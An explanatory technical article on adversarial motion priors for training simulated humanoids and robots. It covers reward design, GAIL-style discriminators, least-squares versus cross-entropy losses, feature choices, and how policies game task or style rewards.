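# Adversarial motion priors as a guard against unnatural humanoid behavior

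## Why simulated humanoids move strangely, and what a motion prior adds

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) is a learned reward that scores how closely a simulated character's or robot's movement resembles recorded motion. Developers add it to a task reward, such as one for running at a set speed, to keep a humanoid from completing the task with bizarre movements. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for computer animation, and roboticists have since used it to train legged robots.

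### How reward trains a simulated body

A simulated humanoid is a set of rigid links connected by joints such as the hips, knees and shoulders, inside a physics engine that computes gravity and contact. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. At each time step, a neural network called the policy takes in the state (the positions, rotations and velocities of the links) and outputs an action. In most of this work, the action is a target angle for every joint, and a proportional-derivative controller pulls the joint toward that target much like a damped spring. In *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), the humanoid's state consists of 197 numbers and each action of 36, and the policy acts 30 times per second.

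After each action the simulator returns the next state and a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Training is divided into episodes, stretches of simulated time (up to 20 seconds in DeepMimic) after which the simulator resets the body. Many setups also use early termination, which ends the episode if the torso or head touches the ground. The policy gets no reward for the remaining time, which discourages falling. Early termination also keeps the training data from filling up with a body struggling on the floor.

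Nothing in this procedure describes how people move. Human-looking movement has to come from the reward, the termination rule, the starting poses or the design of the body, and a simple locomotion reward is mostly for getting somewhere.

### Many gaits, one score

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom on this reward:

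$$r=\min(v_x,v_{\max})+0.02-c$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, and speed above the cap $v_{\max}$, usually 4 m/s, adds no reward. The constant 0.02 is a reward for each step on which the body stays up. The term $c$ is the sum of three small penalties: 0.005 times the square of the horizontal speed, 0.05 times the square of the distance from the middle of the track, and 0.02 times the square of the control effort at the joints. The formula has no term for the arms, the posture of the trunk or the symmetry of the stride. With 28 degrees of freedom, many different joint movements give roughly the same forward speed, and the policy learns whichever of them happens to emerge in training.

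Heess and colleagues report "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". They also found that runs with identical settings but different random seeds produced quite different behaviors, sometimes with no difference in learning speed or final performance, so the reward gave no basis for preferring one of those gaits over another. The same experiments yielded several agents with pleasing gaits on each terrain, which shows that a reward for speed alone does not always produce odd movement, but leaves it to chance.

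In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid rewarded for running forward learned to travel in a sideways skip. Starting the training episodes from recorded human poses, with the same reward, made the gait more natural, though still awkward.

The clearest example is a throwing task in DeepMimic, in which a character had to hit a target about three meters away with a ball. A policy trained only on the task reward ran toward the target with the ball instead of throwing it, and succeeded in 93% of trials. A policy that also had to imitate a baseball pitch succeeded in 75%, so it would look worse if judged by success rate alone. Researchers call this sort of result specification gaming, meaning that a system earns high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

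Unnatural movement can waste energy and damage a real robot. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in simulation to follow speed commands. With no reward for style, the policy moved the robot by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which depends on inaccuracies in the simulated physics. It tracked speed very well, averaging 1.61 m/s on a command of 1.6. Its mechanical cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed, was 5.18 at that speed and 14.03 at 0.4 m/s, compared with 1.41 and 1.54 for policies with a hand-designed style reward. The researchers never ran the vibrating policy on the real robot because it might have broken the machine. The task reward did not distinguish between walking and shaking, and the same problem applies to humanoids.

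### Writing the style by hand

The oldest remedy is to add a reward term for each thing that looks wrong. The hand-designed reward in the comparison by Escontrela and colleagues had 13 style terms, which penalized such things as vertical bouncing of the trunk, joint torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls. Someone had to choose a weight for each term, and the weights ranged from 10 for exceeding a joint limit down to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration.

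One term in that list rewarded the robot for long steps, and *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) explains why designers need it. A policy that has to track a velocity takes many small steps, since these keep the speed of the trunk from oscillating, so designers add a reward for keeping the feet in the air. Rewarding the robot for reaching a position instead let the researchers drop the extra term. At least some style terms therefore correct problems caused by how the task reward is defined.

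A short list of terms can improve a simulated gait considerably. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (Yu, Turk and Liu, 2018) used no motion data. It added a term to the training loss to encourage symmetric actions, and gave the character physical assistance that faded out during learning. The resulting gaits were symmetric, used little energy and came much closer to those of a real person. The method also worked on bodies of different shapes, for which no recordings may exist.

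The main drawbacks of hand-written reward terms are the labor they require and the narrow range of movements they cover. Symmetry and low effort describe steady walking fairly well, but a punch is neither symmetric nor low-effort. Peng and colleagues argue in the AMP paper that such heuristics do not suit every behavior and that developers may have to rebalance them for each new task. They have an interest in saying so, though, and the quadruped results show that a careful hand-designed reward does remove the violent shaking.

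### Following one clip, frame by frame

Motion capture lets developers use examples of good movement instead of describing it in formulas. It records an actor's movement as a sequence of poses, which developers then map onto the character's body. The resulting clip, or a hand-animated one, can serve as a reference motion. It records where the limbs go but not the forces that moved them, so the policy still has to learn by trial and error which actions reproduce the motion.

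DeepMimic did this by tracking. A phase variable runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and tells the policy which frame is due. At every step the reward compares the character with that frame:

$$r^I=0.65\,r^p+0.1\,r^v+0.15\,r^e+0.1\,r^c$$

The four parts of the imitation reward measure how closely the character matches the recording in joint rotations, joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and center of mass. Each part equals 1 for a perfect match and falls exponentially as the error grows. For the throw and similar tasks, Peng and colleagues weighted the imitation reward at 0.7 and the task reward at 0.3. The resulting motions included flips, cartwheels and spin-kicks that looked nearly the same as the recordings.

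A policy can also game a tracking reward. Without early termination, a character could fall over and mime the movement while lying on the ground. The backflip also depended on reference state initialization, which starts episodes from poses in the reference motion so that the policy encounters mid-air poses before it can jump. Without this initialization, the policy learned a small backward hop and stayed upright. The hop earned a return of 0.730 out of a maximum of 1, close to the full method's 0.791, even though a person could easily tell it from a backflip.

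The larger difficulty is that tracking needs a rule for choosing which clip and frame the character should follow. With one clip, the phase variable determines the frame. With several, DeepMimic's simplest rule scored the character against every clip and kept the best match. This worked for five clips of walking and turning, but when a sideflip was mixed with a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of the clips. Other systems add a motion planner, a separate program that picks the clip for each moment, but developers then have to annotate and organize the recordings for it. Even with a good planner, the character must follow particular trajectories, although the developer often only wants it to move in the general style of the recordings.

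### From matching a clip to matching a distribution

The alternative is to check whether the character's movements, taken together, look as if they came from the same collection as the recordings. The tool for this came from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, a generator produces samples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to make its samples harder to tell apart from the real ones.

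Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carried the idea over to behavior. Their method, known as GAIL, starts from the occupancy measure of a policy:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a|s)\sum_{t}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\,|\,\pi)$$

This is, in effect, how often the policy meets each combination of state $s$ and action $a$. Ho and Ermon proved that a standard two-stage approach, inferring the expert's cost function and then running reinforcement learning on it, amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. One can therefore aim at the match directly. An exact match is no use in practice. A finite set of recordings misses most possible states, and the policy would have to avoid all of them. GAIL instead trains a discriminator $D$ to output a high probability for the expert's pairs and a low one for the policy's:

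$$\min_D\; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

The policy then learns by reinforcement learning. In the version that AMP builds on, the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, so no one has to define similarity by hand. Behavioral cloning, a simpler method that copies the expert's action in each recorded state, tends to need a lot of data because small errors lead the policy into states that the expert never visited.

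GAIL in this form needs the expert's actions, which motion capture does not record. Merel and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator only features of the state. This did not hurt performance in a test on a simple two-legged walker. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because the change from one state to the next mostly reveals the action. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi and colleagues, 2018) gave the approach a formal basis by matching the distribution of state transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states. These methods made humanoids walk from motion capture, but the movement was of much lower quality than with tracking.

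AMP still applied the discriminator to state transitions, but made its training more stable and added the discriminator's score to an ordinary task reward as a style reward. This removed the need for the phase variable and the planner. In one experiment, the recordings included clips of walking and clips of punching, but no clip showed both. The task reward was for hitting a target that could be some distance away, and the character learned to walk up to the target and then punch it.

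AMP gives up some precision in exchange. When Peng and colleagues tested it on imitating single clips, tracking matched the recording more closely than AMP did on 18 of the 20. In their survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) do not consider discriminators clearly better either. Newer tracking methods use learned representations of motion to handle many clips, and the survey recommends choosing a method by what the application needs, such as fidelity to a recording or freedom to adapt.

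### Gaming the task and gaming the style

A policy that trains with AMP maximizes a weighted sum of task reward and style reward, and it can game either one.

The runner with the ball and the vibrating quadruped gamed their tasks, earning the task reward with unnatural movement. A motion prior guards against this because such movement loses style reward.

However, the style reward comes from a network trained on a limited set of clips and features, so a policy may earn it with motion that a person would not accept as the reference behavior. This is called discriminator exploitation. When Peng and colleagues gave AMP a single clip of a front flip, the character learned to shuffle forward without falling. When they gave it a clip of a roll and a discriminator that did not receive velocity as an input, the character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Neither experiment used a task reward,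 so these failures were not a compromise between style and task. Peng and colleagues call the shuffle a local optimum, but that does not establish how much style reward it earned compared with a real flip.

The two failures need different checks. A task score will not reveal task gaming, because the runner hit the target more often than the thrower did and the quadruped kept its speed. Similarly, a policy that exploits the discriminator can still get a good style score, so the check has to be independent of the discriminator. For single clips, Peng and colleagues aligned the character's motion with the recording in time and measured the average distance between corresponding joints. The error was 0.056 m for jogging and 0.425 m for the front flip. This measurement requires one known clip for comparison, so it does not work for a character that can draw on dozens of clips.

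## Turning human motion data into a reward

In AMP, the style reward changes throughout training because the discriminator keeps learning alongside the policy. The developer supplies the recordings, the task reward and a few settings, and a program then repeats a short loop tens of thousands of times.

### One round of training

Peng and colleagues start with three untrained neural networks: the policy, the discriminator $D$, and a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onward. They also create an empty replay buffer to store the character's past movement. Each round of training has five steps.

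1. The policy controls the character until it has produced 4,096 transitions, a little over two minutes of movement at 30 steps per second. Episodes start from poses that the program picks at random from all the clips.
2. The discriminator scores every transition from a state $s_t$ to the next state $s_{t+1}$. A fixed formula converts the score into a style reward $r^S_t$ between 0 and 1.
3. The program combines the style reward with the task reward $r^G_t$, using two weights: $r_t=w^G r^G_t+w^S r^S_t$.
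4. The new transitions go into the replay buffer, and the program updates the discriminator several times. Each update uses 256 transitions from the recordings and 256 from the buffer.
5. The program updates the value function and the policy, using the combined rewards.

Peng and colleagues reward a character for moving at a target speed with $\exp(-0.25(v^*-v)^2)$, where $v^*$ is the target speed and $v$ is the actual speed in the target direction. A character that should move at 2 m/s but manages only 1 m/s earns a task reward of 0.78. If the discriminator scores the transition at −0.2, the style reward is 0.64. With both weights at 0.5, the total is 0.71, which is the only reward the policy update receives.

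Training a policy took 100 to 300 million transitions, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores, depending on the task. In newer work, researchers run thousands of simulations at once on graphics processors. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,096 parallel simulations to train one policy for walking and another for getting up after a fall, both with an AMP reward. The getting-up policy learned from its reference motion to push the robot up with its arms. The researchers merged the two policies into one controller, trained it further on rough terrain, and ran it on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot.

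### Updating the policy with PPO

The policy update in the last step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. In *MimicKit*, a paper on his open-source library of motion-imitation methods, Peng (2025) calls PPO the most common choice for motion control.

For a given state, the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the program samples one action from it. After the character has moved, PPO computes an advantage $A_t$ for each action, which measures how much better the rewards turned out than the value function had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximizing

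$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If an action turned out well, raising $\rho_t$ above $1+c$ adds nothing to the objective, so the policy changes in small steps. Peng and colleagues set $c$ to 0.02, while the default in the reinforcement learning library skrl is 0.2, according to its documentation page *Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP)*.

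PPO needs only the reward numbers. In image generation, the generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score, which shows how to change each pixel. An AMP policy doesn't receive this gradient, so it learns by trying slightly different movements and comparing their scores.

PPO is also on-policy, so it learns only from the current policy's movement and then needs new data. Peng calls it "notoriously sample inefficient" for this reason. AMP does not depend on PPO, though. *MimicKit* offers an alternative that can reuse old data, and *Adversarial Priors Unleashed with Soft Actor Critic* combines AMP with another such algorithm.

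### Transitions in place of actions

GAIL's discriminator needs the demonstrator's actions, which here would be targets for joint controllers. A human actor has no joint controllers, so motion capture cannot supply these targets. AMP's discriminator therefore scores two consecutive states, $s$ and $s'$.

This substitution loses little, since the pair $(s,s')$ contains the visible effect of the action, which is what a style reward should score, but it leaves out effort that produces no movement. For example, if a joint is already at its limit, a target slightly beyond the limit and one far beyond it may lead to the same next state, and the discriminator would score them alike.

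The actor and the character also differ in mass, proportions and strength, so some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the discriminator gave a useful reward for a wide range of motions.

### The loss and the reward

The obvious way to train the discriminator is to use GAIL's loss on transitions instead of state-action pairs. This cross-entropy loss passes the discriminator's output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and is nearly flat at both ends. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains that the gradient therefore vanishes for generated samples that the discriminator classifies correctly but that still differ from the real data. For a policy, the reward barely changes as its transitions become more realistic. Under GAIL's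 reward, a transition with a 0.0001 probability of being real gets a reward of 0.0001, and one with ten times that probability gets 0.001, a difference that is easy to miss among the other rewards.

Peng and colleagues therefore used a least-squares loss, which treats the discriminator's task as regression. It should output 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for transitions from the policy:

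$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]+\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\lVert\nabla_\phi D\rVert^2\big]$$

The coefficient $w^{\text{gp}}$ is 10, and $\phi$ stands for the motion features, such as joint rotations and velocities, that the program extracts from the two states before the discriminator scores them. The style reward is

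$$r^S=\max\big[0,\ 1-0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

The scaling and the maximum keep the reward between 0 and 1. For scores $D$ between -1 and 1, the reward has slope $0.5(1-D)$, so it rises fastest where the motion is least convincing and levels off as the score approaches 1. The reward falls again for scores above 1. A score of 2 gives 0.75, the same as a score of 0, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the score past 1.

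The last term of the loss, the gradient penalty, measures how steeply the score changes when the features of a reference transition change slightly, and pushes that slope toward zero. If the score at a recorded step still rose with a little more knee bend, the policy could increase its reward by bending the knee further than the actor did. The next discriminator updates would correct this, the policy would swing back, and the two networks might oscillate instead of settling. If the score is flat at the recorded step, the policy gains no reward by overshooting. The penalty applies only at reference transitions, so the score can still slope elsewhere and guide the policy toward the recordings. Peng and colleagues found it the most important of the components they tested.

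The replay buffer is meant to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch. It holds 100,000 samples, or about 24 batches. A discriminator trained only on the last two minutes of movement could gradually raise its scores for older behavior, and the policy could then return to a trick that had stopped earning reward.

### Why a perfect imitator earns 0.75

One can work out what the discriminator would output if it minimized its loss exactly. For a given transition, let $p_{\text{data}}$ be its frequency in the recordings and $p_{\text{policy}}$ its frequency in the policy's movement (strictly, these are probability densities). Without the gradient penalty, the transition contributes this much to the loss:

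$$p_{\text{data}}(D-1)^2+p_{\text{policy}}(D+1)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $D$ is zero:

$$2p_{\text{data}}(D-1)+2p_{\text{policy}}(D+1)=0$$

Solving for $D$ gives the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*=\frac{p_{\text{data}}-p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{policy}}}$$

The score therefore depends on how common a transition is in the recordings compared with how common it is in the policy's own movement, and no separate component measures whether the transition looks natural.

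| Where the transition occurs | Best score $D^*$ | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the policy's movement | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only in the policy's movement | −1 | 0 |

A policy that imitates the recordings perfectly produces every transition exactly as often as it occurs in them, so the discriminator cannot tell the two sources apart. Its squared error is then smallest when it outputs 0, halfway between the targets, which gives a reward of 0.75. A transition would earn 1 only if it were typical of the recordings and absent from the policy's movement, so the policy cannot keep earning 1 by repeating it.

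Putting $D^*$ into the reward formula gives a simpler expression:

$$r^S=1-q^2,\qquad q=\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{policy}}}$$

In an equal mix of recorded and policy transitions, $q$ is the probability that a given transition came from the policy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $q^2$ over the policy's transitions is at least 0.25, and equals 0.25 only if the two distributions match. A policy can therefore earn an average style reward of at most 0.75 against the best possible discriminator.

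In a training log, an average reward well above 0.75 means the discriminator has fallen behind the policy. This can happen harmlessly for a while when the policy improves quickly, since the replay buffer still contains older and worse movement. It can also mean the policy is exploiting an error. An average of 0.75 is ambiguous too, because a discriminator that outputs 0 for everything gives that reward to any motion.

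Peng and colleagues describe the least-squares objective as minimizing the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. However, the proof in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), which proposed this loss for image generation, requires training the generator toward a score one below the target for real data. With AMP's targets, that score would be 0, but AMP's reward peaks at a score of 1. Matching the recordings is still the best a policy can do.

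### How retraining closes loopholes

A policy could exploit a loophole in a fixed reward until training ended. In AMP, everything the policy does goes into the replay buffer, and the discriminator learns to score the buffer's contents at −1, so motion that earns a high style reward in one round becomes an example labeled fake in later rounds.

Suppose the character discovers a shuffle that appears nowhere in the recordings, and the discriminator scores it at 0.8. The style reward is then 0.99, so PPO makes the shuffle more frequent, and more examples of it enter the buffer. For a transition with $p_{\text{data}}=0$, a score of −1 minimizes the discriminator's loss, however rarely the policy produces the transition. Further training of the discriminator therefore drives the shuffle's score toward −1 and its reward toward zero.

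Retraining also discourages a policy from overusing motions that appear in the recordings. Suppose a person stands still in 5% of the recorded transitions, and the policy stands still all the time. Then $q$ is $1/1.05$, and the style reward is only 0.09. A reward that scored each moment by how natural it looked would stay high, because standing still looks natural.

The correction comes slightly late because the policy update uses scores from before the latest discriminator update. The policy therefore gets the full reward for a new trick in the round when it finds it, though PPO's small steps limit how far the policy can change in that time. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, avoid the delay with a different type of reward model. They update it 128 times on each new batch of movement before computing any rewards, arguing that it must keep up with the policy.

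The discriminator can penalize a flaw only if its inputs reveal it. If a good motion and a bad one produced the same features, they would get the same score. The information must also be easy to use, as shown by the character that held a fixed pose instead of rolling. Its discriminator received consecutive poses, from which one can in principle work out the velocities. AMP's discriminator receives nothing about the task or the surroundings. A character that walks naturally on the spot against a wall may therefore lose task reward, but the discriminator has no direct information about the wall to use in the style reward.

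The discriminator also has to generalize, because the recordings are short and a simulated body will almost never reproduce a recorded transition exactly. The jogging clip lasts 0.83 seconds, and the largest dataset in the AMP paper lasts about seven minutes. A discriminator that fitted the formula for $D^*$ to the individual samples would give every policy transition a score of −1, and the policy would have nothing to learn from. AMP works only because the network gives similar scores to similar motions. For the same reason, when the discriminator learns that one shuffle is fake, its score for slightly different shuffles should also fall. Otherwise the policy can change the shuffle slightly and keep earning reward.

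Zou and colleagues point out that adversarial rewards can become uninformative when the policy's movement is very far from the recordings, because even a good discriminator scores both bad motion and slightly better motion close to −1. Starting each episode from a recorded pose helps, because the character then begins in a state that the recordings contain.

Closing a loophole also does not by itself teach the intended motion. Retraining can remove the reward for a shuffle, but the policy will replace the shuffle with a front flip only if it finds something closer to a flip while trying out actions. If every attempt ends in a fall, the shuffle may remain the best option the policy has found.

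### The cross-entropy version in current code

Much current code again uses the cross-entropy loss that Peng and colleagues set aside in 2021. Zou and colleagues report that this includes the AMP discriminator in Peng's own MimicKit, which they used as a baseline for a simulated G1. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also uses cross-entropy, for five simulated humanoid tasks.

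In this version the discriminator outputs a number $l$, called a logit, which the sigmoid converts into the probability that a transition came from the recordings:

$$\sigma(l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l}}$$

The target is 1 for recorded transitions and 0 for those of the policy, and the reward is GAIL's, $-\log(1-\sigma(l))$.

The best discriminator now outputs a probability of $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{policy}})$, which is $1-q$. The reward is therefore $-\log q$, compared with $1-q^2$ for least squares. A perfect imitator receives $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is again the highest average reward possible against the best discriminator. Both formulas also rank transitions in the same order, so they train the policy toward the same goal.

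The two rewards differ most for transitions that the discriminator is very confident are real. The least-squares reward cannot exceed 1, but $-\log q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so developers cap it. skrl keeps $1-\sigma(l)$ from falling below 0.0001, which limits the reward to about 9.2, and then doubles the result by default. SJTU MVASL Robotics, in the documentation for its humanoid training code, says such a limit is meant to avoid "reward explosion".

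Even with the cap, one transition under cross-entropy can earn as much as 13 steps of perfect imitation, while under least squares it can earn at most a third more than one such step. If the discriminator mistakenly rates bad motion as certainly real, the policy therefore gains much more under cross-entropy, at least until retraining corrects the error. The rewards also differ in scale, so a style weight chosen for one version does not carry over to the other.

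Other parts of the original design have changed less. According to Zou and colleagues, MimicKit's AMP still has a replay buffer and a gradient penalty, and the documentation of ProtoMotions, another library for training simulated humanoids, lists settings for both. In skrl, the discriminator trains on transitions from both the current batch and the buffer, all labeled 0. Besides the gradient penalty, skrl adds a small penalty on the weights of the discriminator's last layer, which keeps the logits from growing large. These penalties may explain why cross-entropy is usable despite the concern about flat gradients, since a sigmoid becomes flat only when its input is far from zero.

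## Choosing the reference motions and what the discriminator sees

Whichever loss a developer uses, the discriminator learns what to reward from the reference motions, and only through the features it receives. The choice of clips and features therefore determines which movements count as natural and which flaws are not penalized.

### The recordings define "natural"

In AMP, a motion counts as natural if it resembles the clips in the dataset, whatever they show. Peng and colleagues trained one humanoid on a single 18-second clip of a zombie's shamble. Another learned from three clips of cartwheels and crossed a field of stepping stones by cartwheeling. Both motions would look bizarre as everyday walking, but each is the correct result for its dataset.

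Peng and colleagues also tested whether the task reward or the recordings determine which gait a character uses. The character had to move in a given direction at a target speed chosen at random between 1 and 5 m/s. Task and style rewards had equal weights, and only the dataset changed. The task return ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Clips | Total length | Actors | Task return |
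|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 56 | 434 s | 8 | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 9 | 230 s | 5 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 47 | 204 s | 3 | 0.63 |

With the mixed clips, the character walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran fast at about 4.5 m/s, although no planner told it when to switch. With only walking clips, it walked at every target speed and never reached the faster ones, and with only running clips, it could not match the slower ones. The walking policy earned a task reward of 0.46, barely more than the average of about 0.44 that the reward formula gives for moving at a steady 1 m/s whatever the target, if all target speeds are equally likely.

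The mixed dataset is also about twice as long as the others and has more actors, so the experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity. But each policy trained on a narrower dataset failed at the speeds missing from its clips, which suggests that variety mattered. The prior worked as intended here, since it kept the character walking even though running would have earned more task reward. Adding clips of running is a better remedy for the low task return than reducing the style weight.

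The data need not show every movement. When Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character learned to recover from falls. If it fell forward, it tucked into a roll to get up sooner, although no clip showed that roll.

Roboticists now often choose clips to suit each command. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) restricts the dataset to walking so that the prior does not reward other whole-body motion. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one walking clip and one running clip from LAFAN1, a motion-capture dataset. During discriminator training, each reference transition comes from the running clip with probability $\hat v$ and from the walking clip with probability $1-\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is a speed on a scale from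 0 to 1, so the examples shift toward running as speed increases. Matching clips to commands also helps when one behavior has much more footage than another, which can lead a policy to neglect the rarer one.

*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps AMP for walking, goose-stepping and stairs but drops it for running and jumping. The stated reason is that the discriminator would penalize the extreme movements needed for speed and height. This avoids the problem of the walking-only dataset, but it leaves the most violent movements without a motion prior.

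### The features AMP uses

Before the discriminator scores a transition, the program reduces each of the two states to a list of features:

- the linear and angular velocity of the root, which is the pelvis
- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet

The program expresses the root velocities and the hand and foot positions in a frame centered on the pelvis. The frame turns with the character's heading, so walking north gets the same score as walking east, but its vertical axis always points up. The features contain nothing about the task, so developers can use them and the same dataset for different tasks.

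Peng and colleagues found the velocities essential for some motions. When they left velocities out, a character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. With the full list, it reproduced the two-second roll with an average joint error of 0.088 m, close to the 0.072 m of a tracking policy.

A pose on the ground can look like a frame from the roll, because a rolling person passes through many such poses. A robot lying still differs from the roll only in the lack of change between consecutive poses, and that change is small even in a real roll. At 30 steps per second, a joint turning at 90 degrees per second moves only 3 degrees, or 0.05 radians, between poses, while a velocity feature for the same joint would be 1.57 radians per second. The gradient penalty probably makes the difference harder to detect, since it penalizes sharp changes in the discriminator's score over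 small differences near the reference data.

Peng and colleagues turned off early termination for rolls because a rolling character has to touch the ground. There was also no task reward to discourage lying still, so the character could hold its pose and collect style reward until the episode ended.

A discriminator can penalize only what its inputs reveal clearly, so developers can check the list of input features before training. They can work out the feature values that a failure they want to prevent would produce, and see whether any differ clearly from those of the reference motion.

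Zhao and colleagues' discriminators would fail this check for some postures. They receive 20 joint positions at each of five consecutive steps, with no velocities and no information about the trunk. A robot lying on its back and cycling its legs could produce the same inputs as a walking robot. The G1 still learned to walk and to stand up, but it also received task rewards for doing so, which a robot on its back would not earn.

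In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the discriminator more information. They trained one policy for Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid, to walk, run and get up after falls. Each frame has 76 features, including the tilt and velocity of the torso, the positions and velocities of 23 joints, and the locations of the ankles and elbows. Because the features include tilt, the discriminator can distinguish a standing robot from one on its back even if their joint angles are the same.

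### Single transitions and longer windows

AMP's two frames are a thirtieth of a second apart. Some recent systems still use single transitions, including *RoboStriker* (2026) for humanoid boxing and *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) for avoiding thrown balls. Others give the discriminator a longer window. Zhao and colleagues' five frames cover 0.08 seconds if they follow the robot's control rate of 50 steps per second, and the ten frames in ReLoco cover 0.18 seconds. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), on moving objects with the whole body, also uses ten frames, each with 131 features.

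A single transition contains the limbs' positions and, with AMP's features, their speeds, but little about how the movement developed. If a knee trembles gently, each pair of frames shows a slight bend or a slight extension, both of which also occur in normal walking. A window of ten frames can show the knee reversing direction, and whether a foot has just landed or has been on the ground for a while.

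Even ten frames cover only a small part of a stride. The walking clip that Peng and colleagues used for single-clip imitation lasts 1.3 seconds. A discriminator with a window of 0.18 seconds cannot compare a left step with the right step that follows, so a character could limp or switch gaits every few seconds without losing style reward, as long as each fragment resembled some part of the recordings.

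A drawback of longer windows is that they give the discriminator more inputs, and so more incidental details by which to recognize the recordings. The ten frames in Humanoid Horizon add up to 1,310 inputs.

The discriminator in *ParkourFormer* (2026) receives eight frames of actual movement and two future frames that the policy network predicts. A separate loss trains the network to make the predictions match what the robot then does. Without that loss, a policy might earn style reward by predicting good movement instead of producing it.

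### Forces and momentum

Joint angles and velocities leave out the forces behind a movement, including any effort that does not change the pose. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025), which studies a four-legged robot, argues that an AMP reward mainly captures the visible pattern of the reference motion and not its passive dynamics, the movement that gravity and momentum produce with little effort.

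Developers usually fill this gap with hand-written penalties. The task reward in ReLoco has 20 terms, including penalties for joint torque, sliding feet, stumbling and ground contact by body parts other than the feet. AMP has therefore not removed the need for such penalties.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, give the forces to the discriminator instead. ADP stands for adversarial dynamics priors. The method does not use human recordings, since motion capture does not measure forces. A program computes the reference data from a simplified model that treats the robot as one rigid body with forces acting at its feet:

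$$m\ddot{p}=mg+f^L+f^R$$

$$\dot{L}=(p^L-p)\times f^L+(p^R-p)\times f^R$$

Here $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $p$ is the position of the center of mass, and $L$ is the angular momentum about it. The left and right feet are at $p^L$ and $p^R$, and the ground pushes on them with forces $f^L$ and $f^R$. For each commanded velocity, the program searches for forces that make the center of mass follow the command. It keeps the angular momentum small and the forces both small and within the limits of friction. Lee and colleagues repeat this for walking, running, turning, sidestepping and walking backward.

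The discriminator receives windows of eight steps. Each step includes the velocity of the center of mass, the angular momentum and part of its rate of change, the force on each foot, and a number indicating whether each foot is touching the ground. The discriminator also receives the commanded velocity and the robot's current deviation from it. The loss and reward have the same least-squares form as in AMP.

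Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated G1. They pushed the robot from four directions, each time changing its velocity abruptly by 3 m/s.

| Method | Recovered without falling | Recovery time | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward without a motion prior | 5.5% | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
| Hand-designed reward on ADP's features | 14.1% | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
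| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |

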